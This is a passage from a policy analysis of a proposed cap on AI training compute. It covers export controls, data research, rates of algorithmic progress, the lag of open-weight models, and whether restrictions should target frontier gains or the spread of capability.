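Chinese developers could also stockpile chips or rent them in data centres abroad. Outsiders don't know how much computing capacity they have. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's estimated total. Their published training runs have grown despite the controls, as the standard formula shows:

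| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

All four exceed the proposed ceiling by factors of three to ten. The controls made compute scarcer than it would otherwise have been, but they never held these companies to a fixed amount of compute.

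### What Chinese developers say they worked on

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the weakness of open models to three things: inefficient processing of long texts, too little compute in post-training, and poor performance on agentic tasks, which take many steps and use software tools. To address the first, DeepSeek changed the architecture and continued pretraining on the same kind of data as before. For the second, it raised post-training compute to more than 10 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. Only the third involved much data work, for which DeepSeek created over 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 task prompts. DeepSeek blamed the model's remaining gaps in knowledge on having used less training compute than its rivals, and planned to use more.

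*DeepSeek-V4* covers data construction in less than a page, after more than 15 pages on architecture and infrastructure. These page counts are weak evidence of effort, since developers may publish an architecture and keep their data methods secret. DeepSeek filtered out templated and automatically generated web pages, expanded its multilingual text and prioritized scientific papers and other long documents. The corpus also more than doubled in size between V3 and V4, which suggests that DeepSeek did not respond to scarce compute mainly by filtering harder.

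Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), fits the claim better. It describes techniques "explicitly designed for maximizing token efficiency", including an optimiser that helps the model learn more from each token. Moonshot also used synthetic data to get more out of the high-quality text available. But American laboratories are short of good text too, so this work need not be a response to chip controls. According to the company's page on Kimi K2, Moonshot had agents practise with simulated tools and users for post-training, then used a model to judge the results against rubrics and select training data.

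Xiaomi has shifted its emphasis towards spending more compute. *MiMo* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its first model on about 500,000 examples from open-source data and its own distilled data. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a 27-trillion-token corpus for the next generation, for which Xiaomi largely reused the earlier data pipeline but favoured text in which distant passages are related. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the main effort was scaling up reinforcement learning. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger model, whose score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The company used larger batches, more compute for grading and more varied environments, and of these changes only designing the environments is a form of data work.

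The Olmo team's comparison implies that Alibaba trained Qwen 3 32B on about 36 trillion tokens, using 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Allen Institute, which the controls don't affect, used about a sixth as much compute on a model of the same size and put a great deal of work into its data. A small budget can therefore lead developers to work heavily on data, just as a chip shortage can.

### The same work outside China

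South Korean developers, whom the controls on China do not cover, describe similar data work. SK Telecom generated new synthetic data using its own models and stronger open ones, and increased the share of programming and tool-use examples, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *Motif 3* describes a data mixture that shifted at every step of a 12.5-trillion-token run, from mostly general text towards mathematics, code and synthetic questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists about 21.6 terabytes of training data. Only a quarter is in the dataset of web and question-answering text, and most of the rest is reasoning, code and rewritten material.

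Companies with plenty of compute also invest heavily in data. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, Nvidia made the Nemotron-CC dataset, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the customers that provide most of Mercor's revenue. The largest laboratories publish too little to show what share of their research is on data.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anson Ho suggests that scarcity could help the smaller companies take more risks, because a failed attempt at a new method costs less when the training run is small. But he doubts that they innovate faster overall. The richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those inventions are not mainly about data, so they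 don't show whether scarcity favours data research in particular.

### Developers' techniques above and below the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of developers' own techniques. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation:

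log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are log(score / (1 − score)), after an adjustment for guessing. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect covers everything that makes one company consistently more efficient, including its datasets and teacher models. An effect is equivalent to a compute factor of 10^(effect / 0.79).

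At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, had almost 5,000 times the estimated training compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best at the start. Shared progress contributed only a factor of 7.5 over that period. Techniques mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and developers' own techniques contributed about as much to that fall as shared progress did.

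The developer effects do not suggest that chip controls made Chinese companies unusually efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate an efficiency factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft, relative to small developers. Their coefficients imply factors of about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 23 for the Chinese company 01.AI, 5 for Meta, 6 for Google and 10 for OpenAI. Microsoft had no shortage of chips. Its lead is probably due in large part to its Phi models, because the formula does not count the compute of their teacher models.

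These rankings are rough. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and the study leaves out reasoning models such as R1. The formula would also understate DeepSeek's efficiency if applied to all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion it uses for each token.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent would not apply under a compute cap, because it describes a period in which compute varied enormously. If every leading developer trained at 10^24 FLOP, compute would explain none of the differences between them, and techniques would determine who led. At that level, if a developer with DeepSeek's estimated efficiency scored 50 per cent, one with Microsoft's would score about 75 per cent. This gap may be an overestimate for runs near the cap, because the two companies' estimates are nearly equal among the larger half of major developers' models.

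The leader would still advance more slowly than without a cap. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the proposed ceiling, and scored 30 per cent. Shared progress alone would have raised a model of that size to about 46 per cent by the end of the period, while GPT-4.5 reached 85 per cent. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow if compute stops growing. A cap would therefore remove most of what drove past improvement and give each company a stronger reason to invest in the remaining sources, including data.

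### The compute that data research needs

A shortage of compute could also hold back data research, because researchers need compute to train trial models, score pages and generate text. According to Epoch AI, most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company that loses access to chips may therefore have to cut its research.

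Published budgets give an idea of the scale. At 40 per cent efficiency, a run at the proposed ceiling would take about 700,000 hours on H100 chips. Against that:

- FineWeb's ablations took about 80,000 hours, or 11 per cent of such a run.
- Scoring all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 hours, or about 1 per cent.
- *K2-V2* (2025) describes 950 billion words of synthetic questions and answers, written by a model with 7 billion parameters. At four tokens for every three words, writing them took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 per cent, plus whatever the model needed to read the source documents.

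Generating text with a more capable model takes more compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the same text, or 12 per cent of the capped run. In reinforcement learning, producing the data can take more compute than training on it. For the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6*, generating attempts took 43.8 per cent of the budget, grading them took 12.7 per cent, and updating the model took the remaining 43.5 per cent.

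These compute needs are a serious obstacle when chips are scarce, but much less so under a cap on the compute used in a single training run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer barred from using its chips for one huge run could use them without approval for thousands of small trials and for generating text. The proposed cap could therefore encourage data research more than chip controls have, unless governments also limited the number of chips available for experiments.

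The other objection is that gains in small trials may disappear in large runs. The best dataset can change with scale, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that small models may do no better than chance on some tests, so researchers learn nothing about the data from those tests. The Olmo team had to group related tests and develop substitute measures to get a usable signal. Agent tasks are probably among the hardest to study this way, because very small models rarely complete them.

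A cap would reduce this problem, though, because developers could test their data much closer to the scale at which they would use it. A trial of 10^22 FLOP is a hundredth of the largest permitted run, but only a fifty-thousandth of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues suggest that repeated experiments may be one reason developers of smaller models seem more efficient, although their evidence for that pattern is not statistically significant.

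### Telling redirected effort from effort that would have happened anyway

The Chinese case cannot establish whether chip controls led developers to pursue efficient methods, because other factors could also explain their interest. The first controls came weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which developers everywhere expanded their work on language models. Chinese companies also had less money than their American rivals, and American accusers say they distilled American models on a large scale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research, but designing chips is different from training models.

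Better evidence would come from internal company figures on the share of researchers' time and experimental compute devoted to data. If the controls redirected effort, that share should have risen at Chinese companies after each tightening, and risen less at foreign companies with similar budgets. The increase should also have been larger at companies without access to chips abroad, and should have reversed when a company obtained more chips. If the share rose at the same pace everywhere, the work would have happened without the controls.

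The published reports tend to support the second explanation. Korean and American developers, who were not subject to the controls, did much the same data work, and the Chinese companies emphasised architecture, optimisers and reinforcement learning at least as much as data. But this is weak evidence about the effects of a stricter cap that left developers plenty of chips for experiments.

Governments could measure the effect of such a cap only if they knew how developers had divided their research beforehand. Scher and colleagues propose a confidential exchange before a cap, but it would leave out algorithms. The United States and China would therefore have to agree separately to report how much compute and staff time went into data.

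## Restricting what raises the frontier or what spreads it

If a cap on training pushes developers towards better data and methods, governments have to decide which of that work to stop. They could define restricted research in two ways. A frontier rule would cover only research that could make the best model better. A diffusion rule would also cover research that makes existing capability cheaper to reach or available to more people. A university that found a way to train a small model to match last year's best could publish the method under a frontier rule but not under a diffusion rule.

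Epoch AI distinguishes between overtaking the frontier and catching up to it, which shows where the two kinds of rule differ. A rule restricting what raises the frontier would cover research on new algorithms and better data, while a rule restricting what spreads it would also cover research on reproducing a rival's inventions or training on its outputs. Reproducing an invention can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

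### The case for a frontier rule

If the main danger is superintelligence, a government can restrict only what raises the frontier, because spreading a capability that already exists does not create a more dangerous one. Such a rule would also affect fewer people. Universities could keep teaching and publishing efficient methods, and small companies could keep building cheap models for their customers.

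Its natural supporters are universities, developers of open-weight models, and countries without a leading laboratory. Pilz and colleagues expect that once individuals and small research groups can train capable models, they will find a wider range of uses for AI, because their interests are broader than those of companies. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can modify open models for their own needs and collaborate on them more easily.

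Some supporters of open releases also think wide access improves security. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

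### The case for a diffusion rule

Leading developers normally stay ahead as their earlier capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers may be able to use their lead for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

A halt at the frontier would take away that advantage, because the leaders would stay where they were while everyone else approached them. Pilz and colleagues predict the same outcome wherever performance reaches a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a noticeably better one. Pilz and colleagues also think a pause agreed among developers would probably work only while few of them had the dangerous capability. The longer the pause lasted, the more developers would be able to build models with that capability.

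The other argument concerns verification, which relies on finding large clusters of chips. Suppose the best model never improves, but researchers cut the compute needed to match it a thousandfold. A group could then train an equally capable model on a cluster too small to inspect, and inspectors could no longer conclude much from finding no large clusters. A group that had secretly matched the best model would also need only a small further advance to pass the frontier. And if governments later decided that such models were too dangerous to run freely, controls on the companies that own them would not apply to a group that had trained its own.

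This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that "endangers the agreement's verifiability" as well as research that leads towards superintelligence. This makes their proposal a diffusion rule, although its wording on compute covers only dramatic savings. People who design inspections and security agencies worried about misuse would naturally support such a rule. Companies with leading closed models would also have a commercial reason to support it.

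### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

The strength of the verification argument depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes similar figures from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guesses about fourfold, and from Gundlach and other researchers, who estimate threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Gundlach estimate comes from the price of running models, while the one Scher and colleagues use comes from the compute used in pretraining.

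In December 2025, a month after the draft agreement appeared, its first author, Aaron Scher, published a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training, which the older estimate left out. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, as follows:

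1. Choose a score, such as 30, and list the models that reached it.
2. Keep only those that needed less training compute than any earlier model on the list.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope was a 16-fold fall each year. Scher's weighted average, which gave some scores more influence than others, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

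As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, a smaller Qwen3 model scored higher after training with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold saving, or about 47-fold a year. The newer model reasons before it answers and wrote about seven times as much text on the tests, so its higher score came partly from extra compute spent answering. But the pretrained versions of the two models, which lack this reasoning, were about equally capable, so the newer one did need less training compute for similar capability.

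In Epoch AI's review of software progress, Anson Ho objects that each line is based on only a handful of models. The line for a score of 45 implies that the compute needed to reach that score fell 30,000-fold a year. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a lot of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold improvement in methods in that week. Leaving out this line would reduce his weighted average from 57 to about 25 but leave the median at about 16. The lower end of his range therefore deserves more trust than the figure in his title.

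Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests or because test questions leaked into their training data. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress. An earlier study he worked on used a similar method and found a median of about tenfold a year, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

The threefold and 16-fold figures can both be roughly right, because Scher measured how quickly others catch up with a capability after somebody has reached it. Followers can distil the first model, and they know that the goal is achievable. He distinguishes this catch-up from progress in methods at the frontier, which may be slower. His higher figures therefore describe progress that a frontier rule would not restrict.

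### What each rate does to the thresholds

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, the time until an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP can do what a run at the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 does now is

years = log(100) / log(r)

To keep unregistered clusters from becoming more capable, states would also have to divide the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips by r every year.

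| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does now | Chip limit needed after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.3 |

If training efficiency improved threefold a year, states would have several years to lower the thresholds or find better ways to inspect. At 16-fold a year, the thresholds could be out of date before states finished negotiating a single revision. At 60-fold, the limit after one year would have to be close to the speed of a single high-end gaming card.

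The same arithmetic applies to models that already exist. Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If the compute needed to match GPT-5 falls threefold a year, a developer could do it with a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP after 3.8 years and with an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP after 8 years, even if nobody builds a better model. If it falls 16-fold a year, these times shorten to 1.5 and 3.2 years.

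The faster rates might not last under a cap, because it would cut off the supply of stronger teacher models for distillation and slow the growth in compute that makes some inventions more valuable. But at the 16-fold rate, less than two years of further progress would cross the gap between the thresholds. Even at the threefold rate, an agreement meant to last for decades could not rely on fixed thresholds.

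### How far open-weight models lag

Much capability spreads through published parameters, without anyone finding a cheaper way to train. Epoch AI measured the lag by taking the open-weight model that scored highest on its combined index of tests each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It was six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

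The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also do not release all of their best models.

Estimates for cyber capabilities, which worry governments most, are similar. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", which is compatible with a lag of several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The same page reports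 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A rule meant to limit the spread of capability would miss one of the main ways it spreads if the rule covered research but allowed developers to publish model parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index about eight months after GPT-5 came out. A group that wants a model that capable does not need to train one. Cheaper training matters more for capabilities that only closed models have.

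A cap would probably change the lag. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, so the draft agreement would prohibit another run of that size. Open developers could then close the remaining gap only with better methods, further training of existing models, or a leak, so diffusion would depend more on research than it does today.

### Incumbents and cheap models

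The main objection to a diffusion rule is that it would protect the companies already in the lead, because nobody else could look for a cheaper way to match their models. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders can keep customers even after losing their technical advantage, by building models into products that people already use or by spreading costs over more customers. Google, for example, has put its chatbot into its search engine and office software.

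Ho's analysis suggests that the effect on competition would be modest in today's market, because laboratories with plenty of compute can copy good ideas from smaller rivals. He guesses that distillation lets a laboratory with a tenth of the compute narrow the gap severalfold but not close it. Under a cap, however, leaders could no longer respond by training larger models, so improved methods would give smaller rivals a much better chance. A diffusion rule would then take that chance away. Governments could require leading companies to offer access at regulated prices, but this would help their customers more than their rivals.

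The loss of cheap, useful models is easier to limit. A clinic that wants an inexpensive assistant needs a model that is cheap to run, however much compute was used to train it. Governments could restrict research that reduces training compute while exempting research that only makes finished models run faster. Leading companies could also keep using published distillation methods to make small versions of their own models.

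This exemption would also allow some research that makes training more efficient, because developers run models in order to train them. Generating and grading attempts took more than half of the compute in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, and a faster way of running models would reduce the compute needed for that and for producing synthetic data. The exemption would work best for methods that save a lot for customers but little in training, such as one that helps only when a model answers many users at once.

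### Judging a method before anyone scales it up

Officials applying a frontier rule would have to predict how a method will affect the best model, usually from experiments on small ones, which can be misleading. At small scales, the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested or found in other research account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while the usual estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold. If the usual estimate is right, officials who relied on small experiments would have underestimated the gain by a factor of at least 220.

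Restrictions based on small-scale tests could cover methods that turn out not to matter. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many inventions "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Failing to restrict a method that does matter would be more serious. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of effort, so a test in 2019 might have cleared one of the most important methods of the following years.

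A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training runs makes the forecast easier, because officials need not predict what would happen in much larger runs. But it makes "the frontier" harder to define, because the best existing models took far more compute than the cap allows. By the estimate for GPT-5, a new method would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 66 before a permitted run could match that model. Hardly any single method saves that much, so a frontier rule that considered only permitted runs would restrict almost nothing. Yet four methods that each cut compute by a factor of 3 would together cut it by a factor of 81.

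Officials could instead ask whether a method would improve the best model in a training run of unlimited size. That test would cover all four methods but would again require the long forecast. A diffusion rule is easier to apply in this respect, because officials would only need to know whether a method makes an existing capability cheaper, which they can test at the scale where small developers would use it.

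### Methods that do both

The two rules would also treat many methods alike, because the performance effect and the access effect that Pilz and colleagues distinguish come from the same change. When a method raises the curve that relates performance to compute, a given amount of compute yields higher performance (the performance effect) and a given level of performance requires less compute (the access effect), so no rule can restrict one effect and allow the other.

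Rules against raising the frontier and rules against spreading capability can differ only for methods that raise just part of the curve of capability against training compute. Some data filters help small models but make little difference to large ones, so they mainly spread capability. Techniques that stop very large training runs from failing mainly raise the frontier. In Ho's account, distillation raises the curve only as far as the teacher's level. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers match the resulting model with less compute, but spending 10^25 FLOP on a distilled model does not produce a better one. A frontier rule could therefore exempt ordinary distillation from a stronger model. It could not safely exempt distillation that merges several specialist models, or training on answers that a verifier has checked, because either can produce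 a model better than any that existed before.

The same method can also spread existing capability at first and raise the frontier later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Until then, the company's research would only spread existing capability, so a frontier rule would allow it. After that, the same research would raise the frontier. To apply the rule in time, officials would need to know how good the company's unreleased models were, as well as what its researchers were working on.
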